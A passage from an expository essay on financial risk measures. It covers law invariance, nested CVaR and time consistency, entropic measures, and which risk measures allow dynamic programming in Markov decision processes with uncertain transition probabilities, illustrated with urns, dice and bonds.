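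The toy margin rule satisfies this axiom with a collection of four measures, each of which makes one listed move certain. Two positions have the same law under all four measures exactly when they pay the same in every listed move, and the rule then requires the same capital for both. If the list contained all ten moves, only identical positions would have the same law under every measure, and the axiom would impose no restriction. SPAN 2's market risk charge would also satisfy the axiom, with two measures, if its stress component is a quantile over weighted stress scenarios, as CME's name for it, "stress value-at-risk", suggests.

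For the urns, let the collection contain two probability measures, one with q = 0.3 and one with q = 0.7, with independent draws under both. Red from the unknown urn has probability 0.3 under the first and 0.7 under the second, and black has the reverse, so the axiom allows bets on the two colours to have different values. Red from the known urn has probability 0.5 under both measures, and so does a match between the two colours drawn. The axiom therefore requires a bet that pays 100 on a match to have the same value as one that pays 100 on red from the known urn. The worst-case rule satisfies this requirement, since it values both bets at 50. The risk measure with p = 5/7 is partially law-invariant, but it values the match bet at 30 and violates the axiom.

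In the other direction, Shen and colleagues prove a general result: a risk measure with Wang and Ziegel's property is also partially law-invariant for any trusted events independent of the differences between the rival probability measures. Here those differences concern only the unknown urn, so the events of the known urn satisfy this condition.

### Credit ratings

Rating agencies already work with several probability measures. Guo, Wang and colleagues report in *Rating Criteria, Risk Measures, and Risk Consistency* that Standard and Poor's and Fitch rate a security mainly by its probability of default, that Moody's rates it mainly by its expected loss, and that the agencies typically compute these figures under various scenarios. For structured products, Moody's considers low, medium and high correlation between industries.

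The probability of default has a weakness much like VaR's. A bond that loses 1% of its face value with probability 2% has the same probability of default as one that loses all of it with probability 2%. Hull and White argued in 2012 that this allows ratings arbitrage, in which issuers design securities to look safer than they are, and that using expected loss does not allow it. But expected loss is linear, so it includes no penalty for volatility or credit for diversification.

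Guo and colleagues look for criteria that reward diversification and depend only on the law of the loss in each scenario. An example with two bonds shows what the scenarios add. Each bond loses 100 if it defaults, a recession and a boom are equally likely, and CVaR uses a tail fraction of 5%.

| | Bond A | Bond B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of default in a recession | 7% | 4% |
| Chance of default in a boom | 1% | 4% |
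| Overall chance of default | 4% | 4% |
| CVaR, ignoring scenarios | −80 | −80 |
| CVaR in a recession | −100 | −80 |
| CVaR in a boom | −20 | −80 |
| Lower of the two CVaRs | −100 | −80 |
| Average of the two CVaRs | −60 | −80 |

A law-invariant criterion gives both bonds the same rating. The worst-case version ranks A below B, as an investor who fears recessions would want. The average ranks A above B, because the worst 5% of A's outcomes in a recession are all defaults, so the other two percentage points of its default probability make no difference. At a tail fraction of 10%, the average is −40 for both bonds. An agency that averages over scenarios therefore needs a tail fraction larger than the default probabilities it expects in bad scenarios, or it may reward bonds for defaulting in recessions.

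In a case study of collateralized loan obligations (securities backed by pools of corporate loans), Guo and colleagues find that averaging CVaR over scenarios improves on both the probability of default and expected loss. So does averaging MAXVAR, another coherent law-invariant measure. Under a weak continuity condition, they also prove that if combining a bond with a better-rated one never worsens its rating, then the rating criterion is risk-averse within each scenario and a larger pool of similar loans never rates worse than a smaller one.

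Fund ratings raise the same issue. Morningstar's rating is equivalent to the expected utility E[1 − W⁻²], where W is the final value of one dollar invested, so it is law-invariant. If a boom and a recession are equally likely, a fund with W = 1.25 in a boom and 0.8 in a recession scores about −0.10, and so does a fund with these results reversed. Guo and colleagues propose letting the utility function depend on the state of the economy. With utility weighted by 1.5 in a recession and 0.5 in a boom, the first fund scores −0.33 and the second 0.13.

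This criterion is not translation-invariant. Guo and colleagues prove that a state-dependent expected utility is monetary and proportional to the size of the position only if it is the expectation under a single probability measure. An agency that wants all of these properties must therefore use a linear rule, like the halved coin rule.

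## Risk measured step by step: nested CVaR

A firm that holds a risky position for a year will value it many times before the year ends. Write ρ₀(X) for the value of a prospect X today and ρ₁(X) for its value after the first piece of news. Since ρ₁(X) depends on the news, today it is itself a prospect. A nested risk measure values X at the last step, treats that value as a payoff to be valued one step earlier, and repeats this back to today. With CVaR at every step, the result is coherent, and therefore monotone and translation-invariant, but unlike CVaR it is not law-invariant.

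### How CVaR can reverse a plan

The usual alternative to nesting is to apply one measure to the final payoff at every date, using the information available by then. This can lead to contradictions. In one example, the measure is CVaR at a tail fraction of 50%, and X depends on a fair coin and then a four-sided die. On heads, X pays −20 if the die shows 1 and 22 otherwise. On tails, X always pays 2.

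- Today there are eight equally likely outcomes. The worst four pay −20, 2, 2 and 2, so CVaR is −3.5.
- After heads, the worst two of the four remaining outcomes pay −20 and 22, so CVaR is 1.
- After tails, CVaR is 2.

CVaR therefore ranks X as worse than holding nothing today but better than holding nothing tomorrow, whichever way the coin lands. Someone who follows CVaR would pay 3 today to get rid of X and 0.50 tomorrow to get it back, ending up with X and a sure loss of 3.50. Someone who foresees the second trade can refuse the first, but has to plan around their own later choices.

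Time consistency rules such reversals out. It requires that if ρ₁(X) ≥ ρ₁(Y) whatever the news, then ρ₀(X) ≥ ρ₀(Y). For the measures considered here, which are monetary at every date and give zero the value zero, this is equivalent to the equation

ρ₀(X) = ρ₀(ρ₁(X)).

If the equation holds and one position is at least as risky as another tomorrow in every state, then monotonicity of ρ₀ makes it at least as risky today. Conversely, assume time consistency and let Y pay the amount ρ₁(X). That amount is known tomorrow, so ρ₁(Y) = Y = ρ₁(X). X and Y are then equally risky tomorrow in every state, so time consistency makes them equally risky today, which gives the equation. A nested measure satisfies the equation by construction.

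Time consistency rules out a reversal in how an agent ranks two risks only if the reversal would happen whatever the new information turned out to be. Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, say it means that an agent cannot change its mind about relative risk when new information arrives. This is too strong, since the expectation is time-consistent but ranks a bet on heads above a bet on tails once the coin has landed heads, and below it once the coin has landed tails.

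Time consistency is also desirable for computation. Acciaio and Penner (2009), in *Dynamic risk measures*, identify it with the principle of dynamic programming, by which a planner solves the last stage of a problem first and works backwards. Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian, in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, point out that a planner cannot do this with a time-inconsistent objective.

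### Two dice

Suppose we throw two fair four-sided dice, one after the other. Bet A pays 100 if the first die shows 2, 3 or 4. Bet B pays 100 unless both dice show 1 or 2. Each bet wins with probability 3/4, so the two have the same law. At a tail fraction of 50%, half of the tail pays 0 and half pays 100, so ordinary CVaR values both bets at 50.

Nested CVaR works backwards from the second throw:

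| First die | A after the first throw | B after the first throw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 |
| **Value today** | **50** | **0** |

The first throw determines A's payoff, so the second throw doesn't change A's value. If the first die shows 1 or 2, B has an even chance of paying 100 or nothing, which is worth 0 under CVaR at 50%. Today's value is the average of the two lowest entries in each column, which is 50 for A and 0 for B.

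Subtracting 49 from every payoff of A gives a reduced bet that pays 51 or −49. By translation invariance, nested CVaR values this bet at 50 − 49 = 1 and therefore ranks it above B, although B is better by exactly 49 at every quantile. This violates stochastic dominance. It does not violate monotonicity, because in two of the 16 outcomes (the first die shows 2 and the second shows 1 or 2) the reduced bet pays 51 and B pays nothing. Choosing the reduced bet gives up 49 of the 75 that B pays on average.

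### Pessimism at every step

At a tail fraction of 50%, the probability measures used in CVaR make any event at most twice as likely as it really is. Nested CVaR allows this doubling at each throw. A loses on one face of one die, so its chance of losing can rise from 1/4 to 1/2. B loses only if two events, each of probability 1/2, both happen. Doubling each probability makes both events certain, so B's chance of losing can rise to 1.

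The effect is severe over many steps. Suppose a bet pays 100 unless ten fair coins all land tails, which has a probability of 1/1,024. Ordinary CVaR at 50% values the bet at 99.8. Tossing the coins one at a time and applying CVaR at each toss gives a value of 0. At a tail fraction of 5%, each step can multiply a probability by up to 20, so three steps can multiply it by up to 8,000.

The number of steps may be the modeller's choice. Suppose a portfolio gains or loses 10/√n with equal probability in each of n independent periods of a year. Its standard deviation over the year is 10 for every n. At a tail fraction of 80%, a mild setting, CVaR subtracts a quarter of the stake in each period:

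| Periods in the year | Ordinary CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 12 | −3.5 | −8.7 |
| 250 | −3.5 | −39.5 |

The nested value grows with √n and has no limit. To keep it at −2.5 with 250 periods, the modeller would have to raise the tail fraction to 98.4%.

Managers told Iancu and colleagues that they expected nested measures to be overly conservative for this reason, but nesting can also raise the value. The prospect X from the coin-and-die example is worth −3.5 under ordinary CVaR but 1 under nested CVaR, which is the lower of its two values after the coin toss, 1 and 2. Ordinary CVaR is lower because the single outcome of −20 makes up a quarter of its tail, whereas the nested measure first averages that outcome with a payoff of 22.

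Some combinations can err in only one direction. Iancu and colleagues show that using the expectation instead of CVaR at one step never gives less than ordinary CVaR, and that using the worst case at the last step never gives more. For X, the result is 2 with the expectation at the die and CVaR at the coin, 1.5 with CVaR at the die and the expectation at the coin, and −20 with the worst case at the die and CVaR at the coin.

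They also characterise the most lenient coherent, time-consistent measure that is never more lenient than a given ordinary one. For CVaR at 50%, this measure also values X at −20, so a firm that wants time consistency without ever relaxing the original standard may have to accept a much stricter one.

Nested CVaR can also express a suspicion that someone has loaded each die separately, possibly after seeing the first throw, so that any face may be up to twice as likely as it looks. B could then be certain to lose, while A would keep at least an even chance of winning. Preferring A is then caution about unknown odds, like choosing the known urn in Ellsberg's example. A person who accepts that both dice are fair can't justify the preference this way.

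### Why the entropic measure gives both bets one value

For the entropic measure, the certainty equivalent of exponential utility, nesting changes nothing. After the first throw its value is

ρ₁(X) = (1/β) log E[exp(βX) | first throw],

and so exp(βρ₁(X)) = E[exp(βX) | first throw]. Applying the measure again gives

ρ₀(ρ₁(X)) = (1/β) log E[ E[exp(βX) | first throw] ] = (1/β) log E[exp(βX)] = ρ₀(X).

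The logarithm at one step cancels the exponential at the step before, and an average of conditional averages is the overall average. Hau, Petrik and colleagues (2022) call this the tower property in *RASR*. The right-hand side depends only on the law of X, so both bets have the value (1/β) log(1/4 + (3/4)exp(100β)).

With β = −0.01, this is 64.3. Working backwards gives the same value for B. After the first throw, B is worth 38.0 if the die lands low and 100 if it lands high, and an even chance of each is again worth 64.3. The reduced version of A is worth 15.3 and ranks well below B.

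The measure is sensitive to scale, which complicates discounting. Hau and colleagues show that multiplying a payoff by c has the same effect as multiplying both β and the final value by c. With a discount factor of 0.9, a planner who uses β = −0.01 this year must use β = −0.009 next year to stay consistent.

### The theorem of Kupper and Schachermayer

The entropic measure is essentially the only one with this combination of properties, as Kupper and Schachermayer (2009) proved in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*. In their setting an independent random number between 0 and 1 arrives at every time step, and payoffs are bounded. In the gains convention, their conditions on the measures ρ₀, ρ₁, ρ₂, … are:

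- Each ρₜ is monotone, gives zero the value zero, and satisfies ρₜ(X + m) = ρₜ(X) + m for every amount m known at time t.
- The measures are time-consistent: ρ₀(X) = ρ₀(ρₜ(X)) for every t.
- Today's measure ρ₀ is law-invariant.
- Today's measure is "relevant", which means that losing ε > 0 on any event of positive probability, and otherwise receiving nothing, has a negative value.

The measures satisfy all of these if and only if every ρₜ is the entropic measure, conditional on what is known at time t, with the same β for all t. β can be any real number or −∞.

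The expectation is the case β = 0 and the essential infimum is the case β = −∞. The essential supremum, which would be β = +∞, is law-invariant and time-consistent but fails relevance, because the best payoff is still 0 when a loss is possible but not certain. The measures are concave when β ≤ 0, and relevance then follows from the other conditions. Only the expectation and the essential infimum are coherent, so all the coherent measures between them, including CVaR, lack either law invariance or time consistency.

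| Rule | Bet A | Bet B | Law-invariant | Time-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 75 | 75 | yes | yes |
| Entropic, β = −0.01 | 64.3 | 64.3 | yes | yes |
| Essential infimum | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Essential supremum | 100 | 100 | yes | yes |
| Ordinary CVaR, 50% | 50 | 50 | yes | no |
| Nested CVaR, 50% | 50 | 0 | no | yes |

The theorem does not cover VaR, which fails relevance because it can miss a rare loss. Kupper and Schachermayer cite separate counterexamples showing that VaR is not time-consistent either.

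The conditions also imply that values add up over independent risks. Let X depend only on the first step and Y only on the second. Then Y has the same value v after every outcome of the first step, so ρ₀(X + Y) = ρ₀(X + v) = ρ₀(X) + v. Mu and colleagues showed that this additivity allows weighted averages of entropic measures with different β, but time consistency excludes such averages. For example, the average of the expectation and the essential infimum values both dice bets at 37.5, but applying it throw by throw values B at 43.75.

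Without translation invariance, more rules qualify. Kupper and Schachermayer prove that a law-invariant, time-consistent rule that is strictly monotone and suitably continuous must be the certainty equivalent u⁻¹(E[u(X)]) of some increasing utility function u. So someone who wants both law invariance and time consistency has to maximise expected utility, and adding translation invariance requires u to be linear or exponential.

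### A proof with two periods

The original proof approximates an arbitrary prospect by a long random walk that stops at a suitable moment, and it needs infinitely many steps. Beiglböck and colleagues give a proof that needs only two, which in the gains convention is as follows.

1. Let Y depend only on the second period. Then ρ₁(Y) is the same whatever happened in the first. Suppose instead that it is at most a on some event A₁ and at least b > a on an equally likely event A₂. Consider an agreement to buy Y for b if A₁ occurs, and another to buy it for b if A₂ occurs. The two agreements have the same law, so they have the same value today. But after the first period the agreement tied to A₁ is worth at most a − b on A₁ and nothing elsewhere, so by relevance its value today is negative. The agreement tied to A₂ is never worth less than zero after the first period, so its value today is not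 negative. This is a contradiction.
2. By step 1 and time consistency, we can replace any second-period lottery by its value without changing today's value. By law invariance, this works for every way of splitting a lottery into two stages.
3. Take payoffs between a low value a and a high value b. Let u(x) be the chance of b, with a otherwise, that makes a bet worth exactly x. Replace each payoff x of a prospect X by the bet that is worth x. Today's value stays the same by step 2. The new prospect pays only a or b, and its chance of b is E[u(X)]. Hence u(ρ₀(X)) = E[u(X)].
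4. Step 3 needs exactly one chance u(x) for each x. This can fail if some bet with a positive chance of b is worth only a, and repeated use of step 2 then shows that ρ₀ is the essential infimum. In the opposite case, a bet with a positive chance of a is worth b, which relevance excludes.
5. A utility function whose certainty equivalent is translation-invariant must be linear or exponential, by de Finetti's classification.

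This covers prospects with finitely many payoffs, and the result extends to the rest by approximation. With more than two periods, the proof treats all periods after the first as one.

CVaR fails at step 2. At a tail fraction of 50%, an even chance of 0 or 100 is worth 0. Replacing that chance with 0 would turn B into an even chance of 0 or 100, which is also worth 0. But a prospect with B's law is worth 50.

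### Asking for less consistency

A regulator may care only about whether a position is acceptable, meaning that its value is at least zero. Weber (2003), in *Distribution-Invariant Risk Measures, Information, and Dynamic Consistency*, requires that a position be acceptable today if it will certainly be acceptable tomorrow, and unacceptable today if it will certainly be unacceptable tomorrow. Acciaio and Penner count these conditions among the weakest forms of time consistency in the literature.

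CVaR meets only the second requirement. Its value today is never more than the average of its values tomorrow, so a position that is sure to be unacceptable tomorrow is also unacceptable today. But the coin-and-die prospect X is unacceptable today even though it will be acceptable tomorrow in either case, with values of 1 and 2.

Weber shows that the concave law-invariant measures that meet both requirements are, under weak conditions, the "utility-based shortfall" measures. Each gives the largest amount that can be subtracted from a prospect while keeping its expected utility above a fixed level. For example, the earlier buying price for someone with square-root utility and wealth 100 is 68.6 for both dice bets, so law invariance holds. Applying the rule throw by throw raises the price of B to 69.9, so full time consistency fails, but the gap is far smaller than the 50 under CVaR. I don't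 see a strong case for nesting when the only decision is to accept or reject.

### When the timing of news matters

The best defence of nested measures is that people may care about when they learn the outcome. Beiglböck and colleagues argue that the law of the final payoff omits this timing, so requiring payoffs with the same law to have the same value is a strong demand once a model describes how information arrives. In their example, two bets have the same odds, but one is settled in the first period and the other in the second.

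Nested CVaR with the same tail fraction at each step does not distinguish between those two bets. Bet A is still worth 50 if it is moved from the first die to the second. The measure penalises B because its risk is spread over both throws, not because the news comes late. The measure favours early news only if the tail fraction is smaller at the second step. With tail fractions of 50% for the first throw and 25% for the second, a bet on the first die is still worth 50, but the same bet on the second die is worth 0.

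It can be reasonable to dislike risk that unfolds gradually if the intermediate results have consequences. Suppose a firm owes 49 and holds one of the bets, and a regulator checks after each throw that the firm's ordinary CVaR is not negative. Today the firm passes with either bet, since its CVaR is 50 − 49 = 1. With A, it fails the next check if the first die shows 1, which has probability 1/4. With B, it fails if the die shows 1 or 2, which has probability 1/2. If new capital is hard to raise at short notice, the firm has a good reason to prefer A.

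That reason doesn't apply if nobody has to act between the throws. The holder then just receives the final payoff, and it's hard to see why anyone would give up 49 to have one die decide the outcome instead of two.

### Adapted law invariance

Beiglböck and colleagues turn the defence into an axiom. They replace the law of a prospect by its "adapted law", which also records how the odds change as news arrives. With two periods, this is the distribution of the odds that will apply after the first period:

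| Odds after the first throw | Chance under A | Chance under B |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to pay 100 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Even chance of 100 or nothing | 0 | 1/2 |
| Certain to pay nothing | 1/4 | 0 |

A measure is adapted-law-invariant if prospects with the same adapted law have the same value. Bets A and B have the same law but different adapted laws, so their values can differ under this axiom. The values still cannot depend on how outcomes are labeled, so if bet A lost on a 3 instead of a 1, its value would have to stay the same.

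Their representation theorem covers measures that are time-consistent and relevant, with a ρ₀ that has the Fatou property. As in the older theorem, fresh randomness must arrive at every step. Such a family is adapted-law-invariant if and only if there are ordinary law-invariant monetary measures r₀, r₁, …, one for each date, such that

ρₜ(X) = rₜ( law of ρₜ₊₁(X), given what is known at time t ).

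Adapted-law-invariant measures of this kind are exactly those built by nesting law-invariant ones. The family is concave exactly when every rₜ is, and the same holds for coherence. In the coherent case, Kusuoka's theorem applies at each date, so every step is built from CVaRs.

The measures rₜ may depend on the date but not on earlier outcomes. A bank could use a tail fraction of 50% for the first throw and 25% for the second. It could not use 25% for the second throw only when the first was low. A bet on the second die that applies only after a low first throw would then have a different value from the same bet applied only after a high one, even though the two have the same adapted law.

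The proof first recovers the later measure ρₜ from today's measure. The value ρₜ(X) is the highest price m such that, for every event A whose outcome is known by time t, an agreement to buy X for m if A occurs is acceptable under today's measure. The price m may depend on what is known at time t. Two prospects with the same odds at time t produce agreements with the same adapted law, so they have the same ρₜ. A prospect that depends only on randomness after time t does not change when the earlier randomness is rearranged, so its value cannot depend on the history. The same measure rₜ therefore applies to all histories.

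One version of the theorem covers streams of payments with known interest rates. The measured risk then depends only on the discounted total and on how information about it arrives over time, because a sure payment adds its discounted amount whatever its date. Under the weaker axiom of cash subadditivity, the risk may also depend on payment dates, and Beiglböck and colleagues leave that case open.

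The adapted law is harder to estimate than the ordinary one. An analyst cannot distinguish A from B using final payoffs alone, and also needs to know what people learned along the way. The adapted law also depends on the dates in the model. In the earlier portfolio example, moving from monthly to daily steps changed the nested value from −8.7 to −39.5. The value therefore depends again on how the modeller represents the risk, which law invariance was supposed to prevent.

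Nested CVaR is also harder to explain than ordinary CVaR, which a manager can describe as the average over the worst half of outcomes. Rojas and Lee call nested measures typically hard to interpret, and Iancu and colleagues say that the nested result has no immediate relation to the measure used at each step.

### Continuous time

When news arrives continuously, there are no separate steps at which to apply CVaR. Instead, the modeller specifies a penalty rate g(t, y, z), where t is time, y is the prospect's current value and z measures how strongly that value responds to news. The news comes from a Brownian motion, the continuous-time limit of a random walk. The value today is the expected value of the final payoff minus the penalties that build up over time. A backward stochastic differential equation (BSDE) defines this value by working back from the final payoff. Like nesting, this construction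 makes the measures time-consistent.

Bensaid, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2026), in *Law-invariant BSDEs and dynamic risk measures*, determine which penalty rates give law invariance. If there is no penalty when there is no news, so that g(t, y, 0) = 0, the answer is

g(t, y, z) = k(y) z²

for some function k. (With several sources of news, z² becomes the squared length of a vector.)

Comparing two payoffs shows why the penalty uses the square of z. Suppose one builds up over a whole year with z = 10 and the other over the first quarter with z = 20. Both are normally distributed with variance 100, since 10² × 1 = 20² × ¼. A penalty of kz² per year adds up to 100k for each. A penalty of k|z| per year adds up to 10k for the slow payoff and 5k for the fast one, so it breaks law invariance. Nested CVaR produces this second kind of penalty if, as the steps get shorter, the tail fraction rises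 towards 100% just fast enough to keep the value finite.

Translation invariance requires the penalty not to depend on y, so k is constant and the measure is entropic with β = −2k. Bensaid and colleagues prove this for concave measures that are strictly monotone and satisfy some regularity conditions. Concavity makes k nonnegative. Strict monotonicity excludes the essential infimum, which stays the same under any improvement that leaves the worst payoff unchanged. Bensaid and colleagues also deduce that a utility-based shortfall measure is fully time-consistent only if its utility is linear or exponential.

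This agrees with the 2009 theorem. Kupper and Schachermayer had already noted that observing a continuous-time measure at a sequence of dates gives a discrete-time measure that their theorem covers.

The new result that looks like an exception drops translation invariance. If the value may also change at a known rate when there is no news, then under further smoothness conditions the law-invariant measures are exactly those of the form

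ρₜ(X) = Φₜ⁻¹( E[Φ_T(X) | what is known at time t] ),

where T is the final date and Φₜ is a utility function that may change over time. The simplest example is the discounted mean. At a continuously compounded interest rate of 5%, an extra sure 100 in a year adds 95.1 to today's value, so translation invariance fails, but law invariance and time consistency hold.

All members of this class, which Bensaid and colleagues describe as rich and non-entropic, are certainty equivalents of expected utility. The class therefore extends the 2009 result for rules without translation invariance and still excludes CVaR. Bensaid and colleagues also remark that translation invariance returns once the value no longer drifts in the absence of news, but k must also be constant in y. If k varies with y, the utility function is neither linear nor exponential, and adding a sure amount can change the value by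 more or less than that amount.

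## Planning with uncertain transition probabilities

Planners like nested measures because they can compute them backwards, one step at a time. In the dice examples the odds at each step were known, but in many planning problems they are estimates. A hospital choosing a course of treatment, for instance, may have limited data on how often patients move from one condition to another. Benyamine and colleagues ask which law-invariant measures still allow step-by-step planning when the odds are uncertain, and they find that at most three monotone measures do.

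### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) models repeated decisions. In each period, the system is in one of several states, and the planner chooses an action and collects a reward. "Markov" means that the probabilities of moving to each possible next state depend only on the current state and action. A reward t periods away is worth γᵗ times its amount, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is stationary if it depends only on the current state.

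The running example of Benyamine and colleagues has two states and one action, and can stand for a machine. A working machine earns 1 per period and is still working in the next period with probability x. A broken machine earns nothing and stays broken. The value v of a working machine, meaning its expected discounted reward, satisfies

v = 1 + γxv.

With γ = 1/2 and x = 1/2, this gives v = 4/3.

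This is a Bellman equation. In general, the value of a state equals the expected reward now plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The value function is the list of values for all states. The Bellman operator T takes any guess at the value function, puts it into the right-hand side of the equation and returns the result. For the machine, applying T repeatedly to a first guess of 0 gives 1, 1.25, 1.3125 and 1.328, and the sequence approaches 4/3.

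If there are several actions, T uses the best one in each state. Dynamic programming finds the best policy by solving these equations. This takes far less work than comparing every policy, since a process with 50 states and two actions has about 10¹⁵ policies that assign one action to each state.

### A risk measure for an uncertain model

Suppose now that the planner considers every value of x between 0 and 1 equally likely. With γ = 1/2, each x gives an expected return of 1/(1 − x/2), so the expected return is itself a prospect, with payoffs between 1 and 2. Benyamine and colleagues apply a risk measure ρ to this prospect.

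The measure ρ does not account for the luck of an individual run, because it is applied to the expected return, which already averages over that luck. If the planner knew that x was 1/2, ρ would be applied to the constant 4/3, even though the machine might break at once. Nested CVaR, as applied to the dice bets, penalised this kind of luck.

Several older models are special cases. Robust MDPs use the essential infimum and plan for the worst plausible probabilities, while optimistic MDPs use the essential supremum. Multi-model MDPs use the expectation, and percentile optimisation uses VaR.

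The answer also depends on how often x changes. If a factory defect determines x, a single draw applies to every period, and the chance of surviving two periods is the average of x², which is 1/3. If x depends on the weather and is drawn independently each period, the chance is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The chance is higher in the first case because a machine that survives the first period probably has a high x, and the same x applies in the second.

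### Why the iteration converges

One can plan with ρ by building it into the Bellman operator. For each possible set of transition probabilities, one computes the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. This sum depends on the unknown probabilities, so it is a prospect, and the new operator returns the prospect's value under ρ.

If ρ is monotone and translation-invariant, the operator is a contraction. When two guesses v and w differ by at most d in every state, applying the operator to both gives values that differ by at most γd in every state.

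1. Fix the transition probabilities and the policy. The two guesses enter the calculation only through γ times an average over next states, so the two results differ by at most γd.
2. This holds for every possible set of probabilities, so the two prospects never differ by more than γd. A monetary measure never changes by more than the payoffs do, so their values under ρ also differ by at most γd.
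3. If changing the guess moves the score of each policy by at most γd, it moves the highest score by at most γd too. The bound therefore survives when the planner picks the best policy.

Each application of the operator multiplies the error by γ. With γ = 0.9, 44 applications reduce the initial error by a factor of 100. The operator therefore has exactly one fixed point, a value function that it leaves unchanged, and the iteration converges to it from any starting guess.

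The second step needs both axioms. The coin rule that counts heads twice is monotone, but it turns a sure 1 into 2, so with γ = 0.9 an error of 1 would grow to 1.8. The proof does not use law invariance.

### Converging to the wrong number

A contraction guarantees a unique fixed point, but the fixed point need not be the value that the planner wanted. The machine shows this for the expectation. If x is fixed, the average return is

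∫₀¹ 1/(1 − x/2) dx = 2 log 2 ≈ 1.386.

Applying the Bellman operator to this value gives

1 + ½ · ½ · 2 log 2 = 1 + ½ log 2 ≈ 1.347.

The true value is not a fixed point of the operator, so dynamic programming fails. Further steps lead to 4/3, which is the correct average for a machine whose x changes every period. The operator multiplies the average x by the average future value, which ignores that a high x raises both.

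The other standard measures give mixed results on the same machine:

| Measure | True value with x fixed | After one Bellman step |
|---|---|---|
| Essential infimum | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR, 50% | 1.151 | 1.144 |
| VaR, 50% | 1.333 | 1.333 |
| Expectation | 1.386 | 1.347 |
| Essential supremum | 2 | 2 |

VaR passes here only because the machine has a single unknown number, x. The return rises with x, so the median return is the return at the median x. This shortcut no longer works when the return depends on two independent unknowns.

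Benyamine and colleagues prove that if the risk measure is monetary and the true values satisfy the Bellman equations, some stationary policy is optimal from every starting state. Under these conditions, policy iteration, which evaluates a policy exactly and then switches to the actions that look best one step ahead, also converges to the optimal value, and each round multiplies its error by at most γ.

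### Which measures pass

The theorem of Benyamine and colleagues concerns rules that satisfy the Bellman equations in every process of a broad class, in which the unknown transition probabilities in different states are independent and the set of possible probabilities is convex. Without these restrictions the requirement is harder to meet, and even the essential infimum can fail it.

For a monotone, law-invariant measure that is not constant, the result is:

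| Measure | Probabilities drawn once | Probabilities redrawn each period |
|---|---|---|
| Essential infimum | works | works |
| Essential supremum | works | works |
| Expectation | fails | works |
| Any other | fails | fails |

It makes no difference whether the equations must hold for every stationary policy or only for the optimal value. Using different risk measures in the objective and the operator does not help either, because Benyamine and colleagues show that the two must be the same.

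Dynamic programming was already known to work for the three remaining models. For the essential infimum, the worst probabilities in one state do not depend on those in another, so the planner can find them state by state, and they stay the worst in every period. For the expectation with redrawn probabilities, independence lets the planner replace each unknown probability by its mean and solve an ordinary MDP. The theorem's new result is that dynamic programming works for no other models. The authors think this explains why no further models compatible with dynamic programming followed the robust MDPs of 2005, despite much interest in VaR and CVaR.

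### The proof

Most of the proof uses one small process with a single action. The start state leads to state Left with unknown probability Z, and otherwise to state Right. The expected returns from Left and Right, X and Y, are also uncertain. X, Y and Z are independent. The process uses each of them only once, so it does not matter whether they are redrawn after each use.

The true value of the start state is the value of γ[ZX + (1 − Z)Y]. The Bellman operator first replaces X and Y by their values. Dynamic programming therefore requires

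ρ(γ[ZX + (1 − Z)Y]) = ρ(γ[Zρ(X) + (1 − Z)ρ(Y)]).

X and Y can be any bounded prospects without gaps between their possible payoffs, and Z any such prospect between 0 and 1. The rest follows from choosing them well:

1. **Sure payoffs.** With constants for X, Y and Z, a short argument shows that ρ(c) = c for every c, unless ρ is constant.
2. **Scaling.** Set Z = 1. Then ρ(γX) = ρ(γρ(X)) = γρ(X), so halving a prospect halves its value. Reading the equation in the other direction covers factors above one.
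3. **Additivity.** Set Z = 1/2. After cancelling the common factor, ρ(X + Y) = ρ(X) + ρ(Y) for independent X and Y. Together with step 1 this gives translation invariance, which the theorem therefore does not need to assume.
4. **Multiplication.** Set Y = 0 and leave Z random. If X is never negative, then ρ(ZX) = ρ(Z)ρ(X).

Additivity alone excludes CVaR. At a tail fraction of 50%, two independent fair coins that each pay 0 or 100 have a CVaR of 0 each, so additivity requires their sum to have a CVaR of 0. But the sum pays 0 with probability 1/4 and 100 with probability 1/2, so its worst half averages 50. Additivity also fails for continuous payoffs. At the same tail fraction, two independent draws from the uniform distribution between 0 and 100 have a CVaR of 25 each, but their sum has a CVaR of 66.7 rather than 50.

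VaR also fails the additivity test on the same coins, but in the opposite direction, because it is 100 for each coin and only 100 for their sum. The entropic measure passes the additivity test but fails the scaling test, as the doubled 100-state prospect showed.

To exclude everything else, Benyamine and colleagues use an earlier theorem. Mu and colleagues had proved that a rule like ρ, which they call a "monotone additive statistic", must be a weighted average of entropic measures with unique weights. The expectation, essential infimum and essential supremum count as the entropic measures with β = 0, −∞ and +∞, respectively.

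The crucial step in Mu and colleagues' proof shows that if every entropic measure assigns X at least as high a value as Y, such a rule must do so too. Goovaerts and colleagues had shown in 2004 that this property, unanimity, leads to weighted averages, but they had to assume it, and the assumption has no natural interpretation on its own.

The theorem needs both monotonicity and additivity, since the median satisfies only the first and the variance only the second. *Meyer risk measures* (2025) describes additivity over independent prospects as "a strong and highly restrictive assumption", but here it follows from dynamic programming. Mu and colleagues derive additivity from a different premise in their work on waiting times. If adding the same independent delay to two options never changes which one a person prefers, that person's certainty equivalent for a random wait must be additive.

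The small process covers only prospects without gaps, while the theorem covers all bounded prospects. To extend the result, Benyamine and colleagues add independent uniform noise U, spread widely enough to fill the gaps, and define the value of X as ρ(X + U) − ρ(U). By additivity, this value does not depend on the choice of noise.

Two eliminations finish the argument.

**By scaling.** Doubling a prospect, as we saw with discounting, amounts to doubling both β and the final entropic value. Since ρ scales, doubling every β must leave the weights unchanged. The values of β from 1 to 2 therefore carry the same total weight as those from 2 to 4, from 4 to 8, and so on. Infinitely many equal weights cannot sum to one or less unless they are all zero. The same argument applies to every other positive or negative β, and only 0, −∞ and +∞ are left:

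ρ(X) = a E[X] + b ess inf X + c ess sup X, with a + b + c = 1.

**By multiplication.** Let X and Z be independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Each is worth a/2 + c. Their product has mean 1/4, lowest value 0 and highest value 1, so it is worth a/4 + c. The multiplication rule requires (a/2 + c)² = a/4 + c, which rearranges to

a(1 − a)/4 + bc = 0.

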